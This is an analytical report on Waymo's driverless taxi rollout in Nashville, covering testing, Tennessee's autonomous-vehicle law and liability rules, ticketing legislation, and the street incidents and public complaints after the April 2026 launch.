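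Waymo's record elsewhere shows the process can miss problems. Engadget noted several software recalls after Waymo's cars hit gates, chains, telephone poles and stationary vehicles, and another after they failed to stop for school buses. A readiness review should cover such ordinary objects. Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said a software release had addressed the school-bus problem but was not a total fix, because every encounter with a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Preparing for a city's peculiarities is difficult for the same reason.

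### Nashville's local hazards

Waymo's papers on the method contain no results for Nashville, but they do show which tests its local hazards would have to pass.

The party vehicles downtown are the most distinctive of these hazards. They include pedal-powered bars, open-sided buses and tractors pulling wagons of tourists. They are slow and oddly shaped, and their passengers lean out or climb down in traffic. The earlier cities provide fewer examples of such vehicles, so supervised driving in Nashville should have been most useful for learning to handle them. If a safety driver took over near a pedal tavern, engineers could simulate the case, vary it and add it to the tests for later software. A Nashville Scene journalist who rode in a Waymo after the public opening reported that it got past party vehicles and crosswalks without trouble, but one ride is weak evidence.

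The main difficulty on Lower Broadway, a street of bars and music venues, is the crowd. People step off the curb between cars, sometimes drunk and often in large groups. This puts Waymo's criterion for pedestrians and cyclists in conflict with its criterion for improper stops. A car that waits until every pedestrian is well clear will do well on the first, but on a Saturday night it may hardly move, and it will then do badly on the second. Edging forward as human drivers do allows better progress but leaves less margin for error. Waymo sets its targets for both criteria according to context, and outsiders cannot see which targets it chose for Broadway.

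When construction adds cones or closes a lane, part of the car's map becomes wrong, and the car may need remote assistance. Waymo sets target rates for "stops", from which the car can recover, and "strandings", after which someone has to fetch it. It also considers the delay to other vehicles. Because the targets are rates, Waymo can meet them in a city and still have cars stuck at building sites. If one trip in 10,000 ended in a stranding, a fleet making 2,000 trips a day would have one about every five days.

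Waymo can deal with storms and ice partly by not driving. If the Safety Board excludes ice from the approved conditions, the cars must be able to detect ice and get off the road, but they don't need to drive well on it. This is harder when the weather changes during a trip. A thunderstorm can arrive within minutes, and a car that stops in the wrong place during a flash flood may be in more danger than one that keeps going. Engineers can test some of these situations by changing the weather in a recorded scene in the simulator, but they need real storms to check that the simulated rain affects the sensors correctly.

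Waymo tested in Nashville from late March 2025 to early February 2026, through the summer storms and part of a winter. It told Nashville Scene that it follows local guidance on driving conditions as well as its own safety policies. In *From the road*, Waymo wrote on 25 June 2026 that its preparations ensured that the cars could safely navigate "fast-changing weather". Waymo did not say in either statement how much rain or ice would stop the service.

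### The test driver's account

The main public criticism from a participant in the Nashville tests came from a test driver who spoke anonymously to WSMV, a local television station. According to Nashville Scene, he quit because he had experienced near-collisions and seen the software behave erratically. The Scene's brief summary does not include the number of near-collisions, their dates or a reply from Waymo.

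Waymo uses safety drivers because it expects its software to make mistakes in a new city, which it can correct before the next stage. Near-collisions during supervised testing therefore do not by themselves show that Waymo removed the safety driver too early. They would be unsurprising in the spring of 2025, but if they were still happening in January 2026 with the software that Waymo was about to release, they would cast serious doubt on the decision. The driver also could not know which incidents would have ended in a crash without him. Waymo runs simulations to determine this, but it has not released them.

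Still, the driver's account is worth taking seriously because he observed the cars from the inside for longer than any journalist and gave up a job over their behavior. It also resembles reports from elsewhere. Richman (2026) wrote in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable maneuvers had injured test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and that some needed months off work. Hard braking may prevent a collision but hurt the test driver, so a system could do well on Waymo's collision measures and still give its test drivers good reason to complain.

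### What changed on 9 February

On 9 February 2026, Waymo announced that it had "gone fully autonomous" in Nashville, meaning that its cars now drove with nobody behind the wheel. They had already been steering, braking and choosing their own paths there with a safety driver on board. The public still could not book a ride, and Waymo had not set a date for opening the service.

Waymo's February announcement was easy to misread because the company uses "fully autonomous" to mean that the car has no safety driver, while many readers would take it to mean that a driverless taxi service had opened. In September, Waymo had clearly separated "fully autonomous operations" from the opening to the public. Its April announcement that it was welcoming its "first public riders" in Nashville confirms that the service had not opened to the public in February.

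The Reuters story *Waymo goes fully autonomous in Nashville* (Babu, 2026) repeated Waymo's phrase without explaining it. Babu wrote that Waymo was "ramping up operations" and mentioned its plan with Lyft to offer rides that year, but did not say whether anyone could ride yet. The story is consistent with Waymo's position, but a reader new to the subject could easily think the taxis were already taking passengers.

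Engadget was clearer on this point, reporting the next day that the cars were now driverless and that Waymo had yet to say when it would accept bookings. TechCrunch's *Waymo is testing driverless robotaxis in Nashville* made the distinction in its headline and explained that Waymo had "pulled the human safety driver" from its test vehicles. Shahan's *Waymo 100% Driverless in Nashville* also described the change as driverless testing and noted that the commercial service would come later.

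Some outlets mistook the start of driverless testing for the launch of the taxi service. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Waymo had "officially launched fully driverless ride-hailing services" on 9 February, then contradicted itself in the next sentence by saying that Waymo planned to introduce its ride-hailing service with Lyft later in the year. Anyone who dates the taxi service from 9 February will count about two months of driverless testing as public service.

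A week before the change, Waymo had raised $16 billion from investors at a valuation of $126 billion, nearly three times its value less than two years earlier. Its parent company, Alphabet, contributed $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal. Mawakana told Bloomberg Television on 11 February that Waymo would go from about 400,000 paid rides a week to more than 1 million by the end of the year. The company planned to expand testing and start new commercial services across 20 cities in 2026.

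Those plans put pressure on the readiness process, because the Safety Board would have to review many cities in one year and the company had just raised billions of dollars on the expectation of rapid growth. Nashville does not look rushed by Waymo's standards. It took about a year, and Bloomberg reported that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides in months. But federal investigators were already looking into the school-bus incidents in Austin and a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo braked from 17 to about 6 miles per hour before hitting a child.

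Waymo's use of remote assistance staff in the Philippines also drew scrutiny at a Senate hearing in early February. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts warned that hostile actors could physically take over such a site and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). Markey's warning overstates what the staff can do, since they only advise the cars. An attacker could still give bad advice or leave requests unanswered, which might strand many cars at once. From 9 February, that concern applied to Nashville too, where the cars no longer had a safety driver to take the wheel if remote help failed.

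## Tennessee's law on driverless cars, 2017 to April 2026

Waymo didn't need a state permit to remove the safety driver in Nashville because of a law Tennessee had passed almost nine years earlier. The Automated Vehicles Act, in force since 6 June 2017, lets a car drive itself with nobody inside if it meets a few conditions, and bars cities from adding their own. In 2025 and 2026, legislators considered requiring a human in driverless taxis but did not do so. They also gave police a way to ticket a car with no driver.

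### What a car needs to drive itself

The Act has eight sections, numbered 55-30-101 to 55-30-108 in the Tennessee Code. Section 102 defines an automated driving system (ADS) as technology that can do all the driving without human supervision. The system must also be able to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a reasonably safe state, if something fails. The definition corresponds to Levels 4 and 5 on the SAE scale.

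"Driving" in the Act covers steering, braking and reacting to traffic, but not choosing routes or scheduling trips, so Lyft is not driving when its app assigns a car to a passenger. A Waymo agent who suggests a path for a stuck car to follow comes closer to driving, but the Act does not mention remote assistance.

Section 103 sets the conditions for operating without a human driver. In the current text, the Tennessee Code's *Operation of ADS-operated vehicle without human driver*, there are three:

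- The car must be capable of following the state's traffic and equipment laws, and its manufacturer must have certified that it met federal safety standards when it was built. Regulators can grant exemptions.
- If the driving system fails, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition.
- The owner must register the car, and a Tennessee registration must identify it as ADS-operated.

The company decides for itself whether its cars qualify. The Act does not require it to apply for a permit, pass a state driving test or submit safety data. The state can act afterward under section 107, which makes knowingly operating a driverless car that does not meet the conditions a Class A misdemeanor, Tennessee's most serious grade of misdemeanor.

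The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 474* (2017) also reassigns duties that normally fall to a driver. After a crash, the car must stay at the scene, the owner or someone acting for the owner must promptly contact the police, and the owner must file any written report. Passengers are responsible for their own seat belts, and an adult traveling with a child is responsible for the child's restraint. If a child rides alone, the parent or guardian is responsible. Section 104 allows people in the car to use its built-in screen while the system is driving.

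### The insurance requirement that expired

The 2017 Act had a fourth condition, liability insurance of at least $5 million per incident. Legislators set this requirement to expire on 1 July 2021 and told two state commissioners to report by February 2020 on whether to change or extend it. It expired well before Waymo arrived, but the law firm Hughes & Coleman includes it in its summary of the Act.

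Two reference works disagree about what insurance Tennessee now requires for driverless cars. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a survey for Connecticut's legislature, reports that they need the same coverage as any other car, which is $25,000 for one injured person, $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $25,000 for property damage, or a single limit of $65,000. *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, lists the ordinary requirement only for Level 3 cars.

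The disagreement probably comes from section 108, which applies the ordinary insurance rules to lower levels of automation but does not mention Levels 4 and 5. Smith's reading is more convincing because the 2017 law also added automated driving systems to the definitions in the state's insurance chapter. That addition would have served little purpose if the chapter did not cover them.

The minimum fell to about 1% of its former level, according to Smith's reading. California requires $5 million and Florida $1 million for on-demand services, while Texas and Arizona have minimums close to Tennessee's. The low figure matters less for people hit by a Waymo, because they can claim more than the minimum and the company can afford to pay. It would matter more if a poorly funded company operated driverless cars in Tennessee, which it could do on the same terms.

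### Who counts as the driver

Section 106 treats the ADS as the driver when it is fully engaged and "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings". This applies to traffic offenses and to whether the car's owner or lessee is liable for a crash. A passenger in the back seat is therefore not the driver, even when alone in the car.

The law names the software as the driver, but software has no money to pay a fine or damages. Under Section 106, who pays depends on product liability law, common law (rules developed through court decisions) and other existing law. Hughes & Coleman's summary overstates the law by saying that the system's manufacturer is legally liable for an accident. The manufacturer is an obvious party to sue, but an injured person still has to prove a claim.

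The two main kinds of claim require different proof. In a product liability claim, the injured person must prove a defect in the system's design, manufacture or warnings, according to NST Law, a Tennessee law firm. In a negligence claim, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by sending out a car with worn brakes. Michael McCready, an injury lawyer, told the television station NewsChannel 5 that the company operating the car is "certainly" at fault when a driverless car causes an accident. That is a fair prediction for most Waymo crashes, since Waymo developed the software and reportedly owns the cars, but it is harder to apply when two companies share the work.

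### What Metro Nashville can still do

Metro Nashville, the combined city and county government, cannot ban driverless cars or write special rules for them. Section 105 preempts such measures by barring local governments from prohibiting or regulating the use of an ADS-operated car that complies with the Act and "otherwise complies with all laws of the political subdivision". An older section of the code, reproduced in Justia's *Motor Vehicles Equipped With Autonomous Technology* (2021), only stopped cities from prohibiting such cars, and the 2017 Act added "regulate". Section 108 makes the Act the exclusive law on authorizing driverless cars, including for commercial use.

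Metro could not, for example, cap the number of Waymos, require a city permit or keep them off Lower Broadway on Saturday nights while admitting other cars. It can still apply rules that cover everyone. Waymos must obey the same parking rules and turn restrictions as human drivers, and they have to stay off Broadway if Metro closes it to all traffic for a concert.

The city also has practical powers. Its police can move a stopped car, and officers have had training for such incidents. An officer moved one at a downtown intersection on 10 April 2026, according to *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic* (2026). The city collects complaints about the cars through its hubNashville service, Nashville Scene reported. It can ask Waymo to avoid a street or share data, but Waymo can refuse.

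It is less certain whether Metro could charge robotaxis a special fee. West Virginia's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* expressly bars local taxes and fees aimed at driverless cars, while Tennessee's Act does not mention such charges. A company could argue that a charge on driverless cars alone regulates their use, and the argument would be stronger if the charge were high enough to keep them off the road.

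### The proposal to require a human driver

Senate Bill 310 and its companion, House Bill 1168, would have made Waymo's driverless service in Nashville illegal. Legislators introduced them in early 2025, before Waymo's first test cars reached the city. The bills covered vehicles carrying paying passengers or hauling goods for hire between states. According to LegiList's *HB 1168* (2025), each vehicle would have needed a licensed human in the driver's seat who watched its performance at all times and could take control. The requirement would not have applied to privately used driverless cars.

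Two years earlier, nearly 50 members and retirees of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had gone to Nashville to argue for human operators. They opposed a bill that would have let driverless trucks follow a lead truck with a person on board. The Teamsters (2023) said the bill threatened jobs and public safety. The jobs argument applies directly to taxis, because a robotaxi saves money mainly by not paying a driver. The safety argument depends on a person being able to step in when the software fails. It weakens as the software improves, because people struggle to stay alert when they almost never have to act.

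The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed the bill. In a backgrounder, *Tennessee Senate Bill 310 would prohibit driverless vehicles*, the foundation warned that requiring a human in every car would remove the business reason for building robotaxis and delay a safer technology. It cited research by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims with Waymo's system than with human drivers. It also noted that California's governor had twice vetoed similar bills on trucks.

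Two of the foundation's other arguments are weaker. It said Tennessee would be the only state with a blanket statutory ban on commercial driverless vehicles. That may be true of the exact legal form, but IIHS lists Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont as allowing only testing with a licensed driver in the car, which also rules out a driverless taxi service. The foundation also argued that the state needs no new powers because operating a driverless car that fails to follow the rules of the road is a misdemeanor, but section 103 only requires the car to be *capable* of following them. One illegal turn would not prove it incapable, although many repetitions of the same mistake might.

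Neither bill became law in its original form. The Senate bill went to the Transportation and Safety Committee on 12 February 2025, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *TN SB0310* (2025). On 11 March a House subcommittee put off its version until 2026, according to Open States' *HB 1168* (2025).

By the time the House took up the bill again, it had become much milder. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Rep. Greg Vital advances legislation supporting veterans, public safety and conservation* (2026) described it as directing a state advisory commission to study driverless vehicles and recommend future rules. The bill went to a finance subcommittee on 17 March 2026. LegiPlex's *Tennessee House Bill HB1168* (2025) lists no later step, so even this version does not appear to have passed.

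### How police can ticket a car without a driver

The 2017 Act made the ADS the driver for traffic offenses but did not explain how an officer should ticket it. Police in San Bruno, California, had the same problem when they stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. According to Land Line, a trucking magazine, they contacted the company but could not issue a ticket, and wrote online that their citation books had no "box for robot".

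Senate Bill 2253 dealt with this in Tennessee by allowing police to mail the citation to the car's registered owner. On 23 March 2026 the Senate passed it by 27 votes to 2 and the House by 86 to 0. The governor signed it on 13 April, and it took effect that day as Public Chapter 726, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 2253* (2026). Waymo had begun carrying the public in Nashville six days earlier.

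The Senate replaced the bill's whole text before passing it. Under the original wording, police would have had to mail a notice or citation whenever an officer determined that a driverless car had broken a traffic law. The enacted version, in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2253*, says that a state or local police agency "may" adopt a policy for enforcing traffic law against these cars. If the agency adopts one, it must follow this procedure:

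1. A certified officer determines that the ADS committed a traffic offense.
2. Within 20 business days of the offense, the agency sends a notice or citation by first-class mail to the registered owner. The deadline can slip if there are irregularities in the car's registration.
3. The owner has 30 days from the mailing date to pay. The notice must state the fine and separately list any extra fees or court costs that could follow.
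4. If the owner does not pay, the agency cannot add a penalty until it has mailed a second notice allowing another 30 days.

The owner can contest the charge or pay by mail without going to court. If the owner contests the charge and the court finds that the ADS committed the offense, the owner may also have to pay fees or court costs.

About a month after public rides began, NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law* reported that the city's police could ticket Waymos by mail. The story does not mention whether the police department had adopted the policy that the procedure depends on. Waymo told the station that it had worked with Metro on the bill. The company had little reason to object, since a few traffic fines cost it almost nothing and the law makes its cars look more accountable.

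The 2026 law does not provide for suspending a fleet after repeated traffic offenses. Human drivers who keep breaking traffic laws can lose their licenses, which often deters them more than a fine does, but an automated driving system has no license to lose. If one software error causes 50 cars to make the same illegal turn, police can send 50 citations, but the procedure does not let them order Waymo to fix the software.

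### An illegal turn in a Waymo booked through Lyft

Suppose a passenger books a ride on Lyft's app in the fall of 2026 and gets a Waymo. A police officer sees the car turn left downtown where a sign forbids it. The officer cannot cite the passenger, because the automated driving system was driving. Arranging the trip does not make Lyft the driver or the car's owner.

If the police department has adopted a policy, it mails the citation to the registered owner. That is presumably Waymo, which reportedly owns the cars, but they could be registered to a related company. If the offense happens on a Monday and there are no holidays in between, the department has until the Monday four weeks later to mail the first notice. If it waits until then and sends the second notice as soon as the first 30 days are up, the owner faces no extra penalty until about 88 days after the offense.

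The registered owner is responsible for paying the citation. Waymo's contract with Lyft might let it recover the money if Flexdrive caused the mistake, perhaps by leaving a camera misaligned. If investment firms start buying robotaxi fleets, as Lyft expects, Tennessee's rule would send the citation to an investor instead of the company whose software made the turn. The Texas Legislature avoided this problem by directing citations to the holder of the state authorization under which a driverless car operates.

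Suppose the car hits a cyclist during the turn. The cyclist could sue Waymo for product liability over the software, for negligence in running the service, or both. If poor maintenance contributed, the cyclist could also sue Flexdrive. A claim against Lyft for arranging the ride would be harder, unless Lyft had itself been careless.

Tennessee divides damages by each party's share of the fault. Suppose the cyclist's losses are $200,000, and a jury finds Waymo 70% at fault, Flexdrive 10%, and the cyclist 20% for riding without lights. Under the rule as the Tennessee Board of Law Examiners (2019) explains it, the cyclist would recover $140,000 from Waymo and $20,000 from Flexdrive. A cyclist at least half at fault would recover nothing.

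The law leaves several points unclear in this example:

- **The standard of care.** The Act does not say whether a court should compare the ADS with a careful human driver or with other automated systems. An error that a person could easily make might still count as a defect in software.
- **Who was driving if Flexdrive ignored instructions.** Under section 106, the ADS counts as the driver only if someone operated it reasonably and as the manufacturer instructed. The state's general traffic code treats an engaged ADS as the driver without that condition. If Flexdrive sent out a car against Waymo's instructions, the two rules could give different answers, and the Act does not name another driver.
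- **The owner's responsibility for the software.** An employer is usually liable for a careless employee at the wheel, but the Act does not say whether an ADS stands in the same relationship to the car's owner. This matters less while Waymo is both the owner and the developer, because the cyclist can sue it in either role.
- **Remote assistance.** If an agent had suggested the turn, the cyclist could argue that the agent was negligent, even though the software was legally the driver.

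### State rules or city rules

The best argument for one statewide rule is that cars cross city limits. If Nashville required a safety driver on Friday nights and a neighboring city banned pickups on certain streets, a company would need different procedures within a single trip. Differing local rules would be even worse for long-distance trucks. Cities also rarely have the engineers to judge a driving system, and a council could use safety as an excuse to protect local taxi drivers from competition.

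The argument for city control is that local governments know their streets and deal with the problems. Nashville's police have to move a Waymo that blocks a junction, and Metro knows when the crowds on Broadway will make driving hardest. The Teamsters also want local control. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that a union spokesperson said in May 2026 that the Teamsters would fight bills that lacked a human-operator requirement and a right for communities to set their own rules. Local control also gives the union more places to try to stop driverless cars.

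There are strong reasons for uniform driving standards, but they are a weaker defense of Tennessee's system, because the state took away cities' power to review driverless cars and does not review them itself. In California, a state agency must approve a company's cars before they carry the public. Tennessee could keep uniform statewide driving rules while letting cities decide where robotaxis stop for passengers or requiring companies to report blocked streets. Senate Bill 2253 shows that Metro can get help from the legislature when Waymo agrees with it, but getting help with a proposal that Waymo opposed would be harder.

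Congress could also overrule Tennessee on driverless cars. On 10 February 2026, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set national safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Congress had not passed any such law by early May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026).

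## The first public rides and the problems on the streets, April to August 2026

Waymo carried its first public passengers in Nashville on Tuesday 7 April 2026, eight weeks after it removed the safety drivers. Anyone could download the app and join a waiting list, and Waymo invited people from the list in batches. It also posted access codes on social media that let some people on the list skip ahead. In launch week, Pointer and Hauser reported in *Waymo officially launches its first self-driving car rides across Nashville* that thousands had signed up. The Daily Wire's *Is Anyone Safe In A Car With No Driver?* put the list at "tens of thousands".

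Waymo planned to start with "around a couple dozen" cars, according to AutoKaam's *52 Complaints, No Control*, an online article that seems to rely mostly on someone else's reporting. Axios (2026) explained that in other cities opening that spring, Waymo was inviting riders gradually while it added cars and expanded its charging and maintenance. The same reasoning fits Nashville, where two dozen cars could not have served everyone who wanted to try one in the first week.

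The service area covered 60 square miles around the urban core, about 12% of Davidson County. It included Lower Broadway, Midtown, Germantown, 12 South, East Nashville and Inglewood, and stayed at about that size until the fall, when it grew to roughly 80 square miles, according to Williams in *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas*.

The cars did not use interstates, which made some trips slower. A human driver going from Inglewood to 12 South can take the highway around downtown, while a Waymo had to drive through downtown on ordinary streets. Waymo was testing at the airport but did not serve it, which ruled out one of the most useful trips for tourists.

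Within those limits, the service ran day and night. Each Jaguar took up to four passengers and unlocked only for the person who had booked it. Riders could set the temperature and music on a touchscreen, press a button to make the car pull over, or call a support agent. During the city's marathon in late April, a Nashville Scene editor found that the app ruled out some routes and pickup points because of road closures.

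### Fares

The evidence on what the first rides cost is limited and contradictory. AutoKaam reported that passengers were paying about twice the price of conventional ride-hailing. The Daily Wire's writer, who rode as the guest of a Waymo spokesperson, thought the price difference between Waymo and its rivals had shrunk to "just a few bucks". The writer cited unspecified "recent numbers", which must have come mostly from other cities because the Nashville service had only just opened.

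Neither account compares prices for the same trip at the same time, which a fair test would require because fares change with demand. The two accounts also disagree less than they seem to about short trips, where a small difference in dollars can be a large percentage. If a ride costs $7 on Lyft and $11 in a Waymo, the Waymo costs $4, or 57%, more. A $2 tip to the Lyft driver would halve the gap.

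Waymo probably charged noticeably more than Uber and Lyft in April. It had a long waiting list and few cars, so it had little reason to undercut them.

### The June opening and the rumor of a pause

Waymo stopped requiring invitations on 25 June, so anyone in Nashville could download the app and book a ride. Alvarez (2026) noted in *Waymo opens Nashville robotaxi service to all riders, no invite code required* that Waymo had already made the same change in Miami and Orlando. In its announcement, Waymo said it had carried "tens of thousands of riders" from its Nashville list since April.

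That figure is plausible for such a small fleet. The invitation stage lasted 79 days, so if 20,000 people each took one ride, the service averaged about 250 rides a day, or 10 to 11 for each of two dozen cars. The true number of rides was probably higher, because some people rode more than once and Waymo was adding cars.

Four days after the announcement, a local radio station suggested in *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers* (Byrom, 2026) that the cars had been away. The item said "They're baaack.. wish they weren't" and told listeners they would start noticing more Waymos on the streets again. Someone who read only this item could easily conclude that Waymo had suspended the service in the spring.

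The service almost certainly had not paused. Byrom gave no date or reason for a pause, and the only news in the item was that everyone could now book a ride. Waymo described carrying passengers continuously since April, and Alvarez reported only that the invitations had ended. In May, NewsChannel 5 was covering Waymos in traffic as a current problem. The word "back" was most likely loose writing, perhaps prompted by the growing number of cars. The service could have stopped for a few hours during a storm, but nothing in these accounts points to a longer suspension.

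### The car on Broadway

The best-documented incident of the first months happened on the service's first Friday night, 10 April. At about 9 p.m., police went to a downtown street where a Waymo had stopped in a crosswalk and was blocking the intersection. Hoodline's *Officer Drives Waymo After Robot Taxi Blocks Broadway in Nashville* (2026) placed it near Broadway and 4th Avenue North, in the middle of the bar district.

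Body-camera footage shows crowds walking past while police officers tried to get into the car. Once a window came down, an officer climbed in and spoke to a Waymo representative, who verified the officer's identity. The officer then drove the car out of the intersection, according to *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic*. BroBible's *Waymo Wreaks Havoc On Nashville As Driverless Vehicles Turn Into Oncoming Traffic* (2026) reported that officers had moved a Waymo to a nearby parking lot that weekend so that it could return to service later. This was probably the same car.

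The time, place and outcome are therefore well established, but the cause is not. A witness, Stephanie Bartenope, told the video agency Storyful that the car "didn't know what to do", but she was describing how it looked from the street. The software may have calculated that the car could not move safely with so many people around it, or the car may have been waiting for a reply from remote assistance. Waymo's procedure is to send a roadside crew when a car cannot continue, but the police got there first or could not wait.

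The officer's method worked, but it depended on someone on the other end of a call. A delay of a few minutes would be more serious if the car were blocking an ambulance instead of a crosswalk. Police had already moved another Waymo out of an intersection in March, before public rides began.

### Wrong turns near the Ryman

The evidence for several other first-week incidents comes from short TikTok clips that BroBible collected. In one, a Waymo turned left in front of the Ryman Auditorium, a concert hall just off Broadway, onto a one-way street that was closed to traffic at the time. The person who posted it wrote that a passenger was inside. In another, a Waymo that had already passed the same street made a long U-turn. In the caption, the person who posted it gave the date as 10 April and complained that the car was holding up traffic coming down the hill. A third clip, without a date or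 location, shows what BroBible describes as a U-turn "right into oncoming traffic".

The clips are good evidence that the cars made awkward maneuvers, but much weaker evidence of danger, because they don't show how far away the oncoming cars were, whether anyone had to brake hard, or how each episode ended. BroBible reported no collision in any of them. It was careless with Waymo's national total, which it gave as about 50,000 paid rides a week when a company spokesperson had just told NewsChannel 5 that the number was 500,000.

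The turn by the Ryman is the most informative of the three. Nashville often closes downtown streets for events, sometimes at short notice. The app handled the marathon closures well a few weeks later, but organizers publish a marathon route long in advance, so Waymo could enter it before race day. When a street closes without warning, the car has to recognize the barriers itself, or another car has to encounter them first and share the information. If the clip's caption is accurate, the car by the Ryman failed to handle this kind of closure.

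### Construction zones

Another clip in BroBible's collection shows construction workers trying to point a Waymo in the right direction. It is tagged as coming from the Gulch, a district of new apartment towers southwest of downtown. The clip does not show what the car eventually did.

By late April, Nashville Scene had reported that cars were getting stuck in construction sites and in 12 South, a busy shopping street. Hoodline wrote that the local television station WSMV had documented a pattern of Waymos stopping in intersections, attempting restricted turns and creeping around street crews. Construction seems to have been a recurring problem, but these reports don't give enough detail to tell how often cars got stuck or for how long.

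Workers' hand signals are hard for any self-driving car to interpret because they vary from person to person and can contradict the signs. A remote agent can usually tell what a worker means by a wave, but the car has to send a request first, and the workers have to wait for the response.

### The train crossing

In early May, several Waymos had trouble while waiting in traffic at a train crossing. NewsChannel 5 reported that "a couple" of them started to leave the line and got in the way of oncoming traffic. The incident was caught on camera, but the station's written story does not include the crossing's name, the date or how the cars got out. The station also reported that Waymo's cars had been involved in no serious injuries or devastating crashes in Nashville up to then.

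Human drivers also get impatient at train crossings, and some pull out of the line, but the Waymos all run the same software. If it treats a line of stationary cars as an obstruction to drive around, every Waymo in the line may pull out within a minute or so, and together they can block a road that one car would only have narrowed. The problem will become more common as the fleet grows unless Waymo corrects the software, and a correction should also reach every car.

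### The school-bus report

The most serious allegation, and the one with the weakest evidence, came from AutoKaam, which wrote that a Waymo "appeared to ignore a school bus and proceed through a crosswalk" at some point before 26 April. It gave no date, street or source, and did not say whether the bus had its stop arm out or children were crossing, so it is impossible to tell whether the car broke the law.

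The report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Nashville is believable because Waymo's cars had already done this in Austin. It remains unconfirmed, however, and should not count as an established incident.

### Complaints to hubNashville

Residents can report problems with driverless cars through hubNashville, the city's system for non-emergency requests. The city's transportation department set up a place for such complaints during the 2025 tests, Nashville Scene reported that year. On 8 April 2026, the day after the launch, Axios described hubNashville's section on autonomous vehicles as new, but the city had probably reorganized the page or made it easier to find.

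Two totals circulated in April:

| Total | Published | What it counted | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 33 | By 20 April | Complaints "in the past month" | The television station WKRN, as reported by Hoodline |
| 52 | By 26 April | Complaints mentioning Waymo since 7 April | The Nashville Banner, as reported by Nashville Scene and AutoKaam |

The Banner is a local nonprofit news outlet. Nashville Scene credited it with a count of "more than 50" since the launch, and AutoKaam gave the exact number. One of AutoKaam's listed sources, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Bring Viral Incidents and Policy Predicaments to Nashville*, is probably the Banner's report.

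The two totals cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. WKRN's month began around 20 March, more than two weeks before the public could ride, and the Banner's count ended several days after WKRN's. Since all 52 complaints came in after the launch, Metro must have received at least 19 of them after WKRN's count ended.

Byrom mentioned the complaint system in June, and The Pamphleteer, a local newsletter, mentioned it in August, but neither gave a newer total. So it is unclear whether complaints rose as the fleet grew or fell as people got used to the cars and Waymo improved the software.

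AutoKaam argued that 52 complaints in three weeks implied a rate "far higher than human-driven ride-hailing". That may be true, since it amounts to about two complaints per car, but the article gives no figure for human drivers. A fair comparison would be difficult because Waymos are easy to recognize and have their own complaint page, while someone cut off by a Lyft driver may not know that the car was a Lyft. Several people can also report the same stuck car, and other incidents may go unreported, so the totals are better evidence of public annoyance than of how often the cars went wrong.

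AutoKaam is also generally unreliable. It predicted that Waymo would soon expand to Austin and Phoenix, where the company had already been carrying passengers for some time.

### The city's response and Waymo's replies

Mayor Freddie O'Connell's office at first declined to comment on the cars, according to AutoKaam, and pointed to the state law that prevents Nashville from regulating them. By May, O'Connell was more direct, telling NewsChannel 5 that "just in a few weeks with a few cars in the roads", the city had already seen "some difficult scenarios". He was concerned that if two dozen cars could block a downtown intersection and a road by a train crossing within a month, the hundreds Waymo planned might do so every day.

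Vice Mayor Angie Henderson was less critical of Waymo. She said that Nashville's "messy, busy streets" are a challenge for any vehicle, with or without a human driver. Her point is fair, but Waymo chose those streets and had tested on them for a year.

Police officers had been trained to handle the cars, and the department had contacts at Waymo for reporting traffic violations. The company says it has trained more than 30,000 first responders across the country. The training evidently helped on Broadway, although it also means the city's officers spend part of a busy Friday night solving a private company's problem. By May, a new state law also let police mail citations to a car's owner.

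One of Waymo's two answers to the criticism was that the awkward pauses resulted from caution, according to Hoodline. This is convincing for a car that stops in a crowd, since the alternative is to keep moving among pedestrians, but it does not explain a U-turn into traffic or a car that pulls out of line at a train crossing.

Waymo also argued that human drivers are worse. In a statement to NewsChannel 5, it called the status quo on Nashville's roads "unacceptable" and pointed to more than 30 traffic deaths in the city that year, including 13 pedestrians. If the cars do prevent deaths, that matters far more than some blocked intersections. But it was far too early for a few dozen cars to have had a measurable effect on deaths in Nashville, and the possibility of saving lives doesn't excuse Waymo for being slow to fix the problems that residents were complaining about.

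A spokesperson also told the station that Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips were "a lot of trips where it all goes right". That figure covers all of the company's trips, including some with the kinds of incident that people in Nashville were filming.

Governor Bill Lee welcomed Waymo in its launch announcement, saying that it expanded mobility in ways the state could not achieve on its own. Nashville Scene objected that residents had been hoping for better buses. Even if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, a robotaxi does far less to reduce traffic than a bus with 40 people on it, because a person riding alone in a robotaxi takes up as much road as a person driving alone, and the car may also travel empty between passengers.

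### What riders and residents thought

A Nashville Scene editor took a Waymo in April from downtown to Wedgewood-Houston, a neighborhood to the south. The editor found the empty driver's seat "plain creepy" and the turning a little rigid, but the car made a busy left turn without trouble and kept to the speed limit. The editor felt nervous among the downtown crowds but relaxed on quieter streets, and concluded that it was too early to call the service safe.

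The Daily Wire's writer loved the ride and reported that the car smoothly avoided a jaywalker. The two rides were probably similar, and the accounts differ in tone largely because the writers expected different things.

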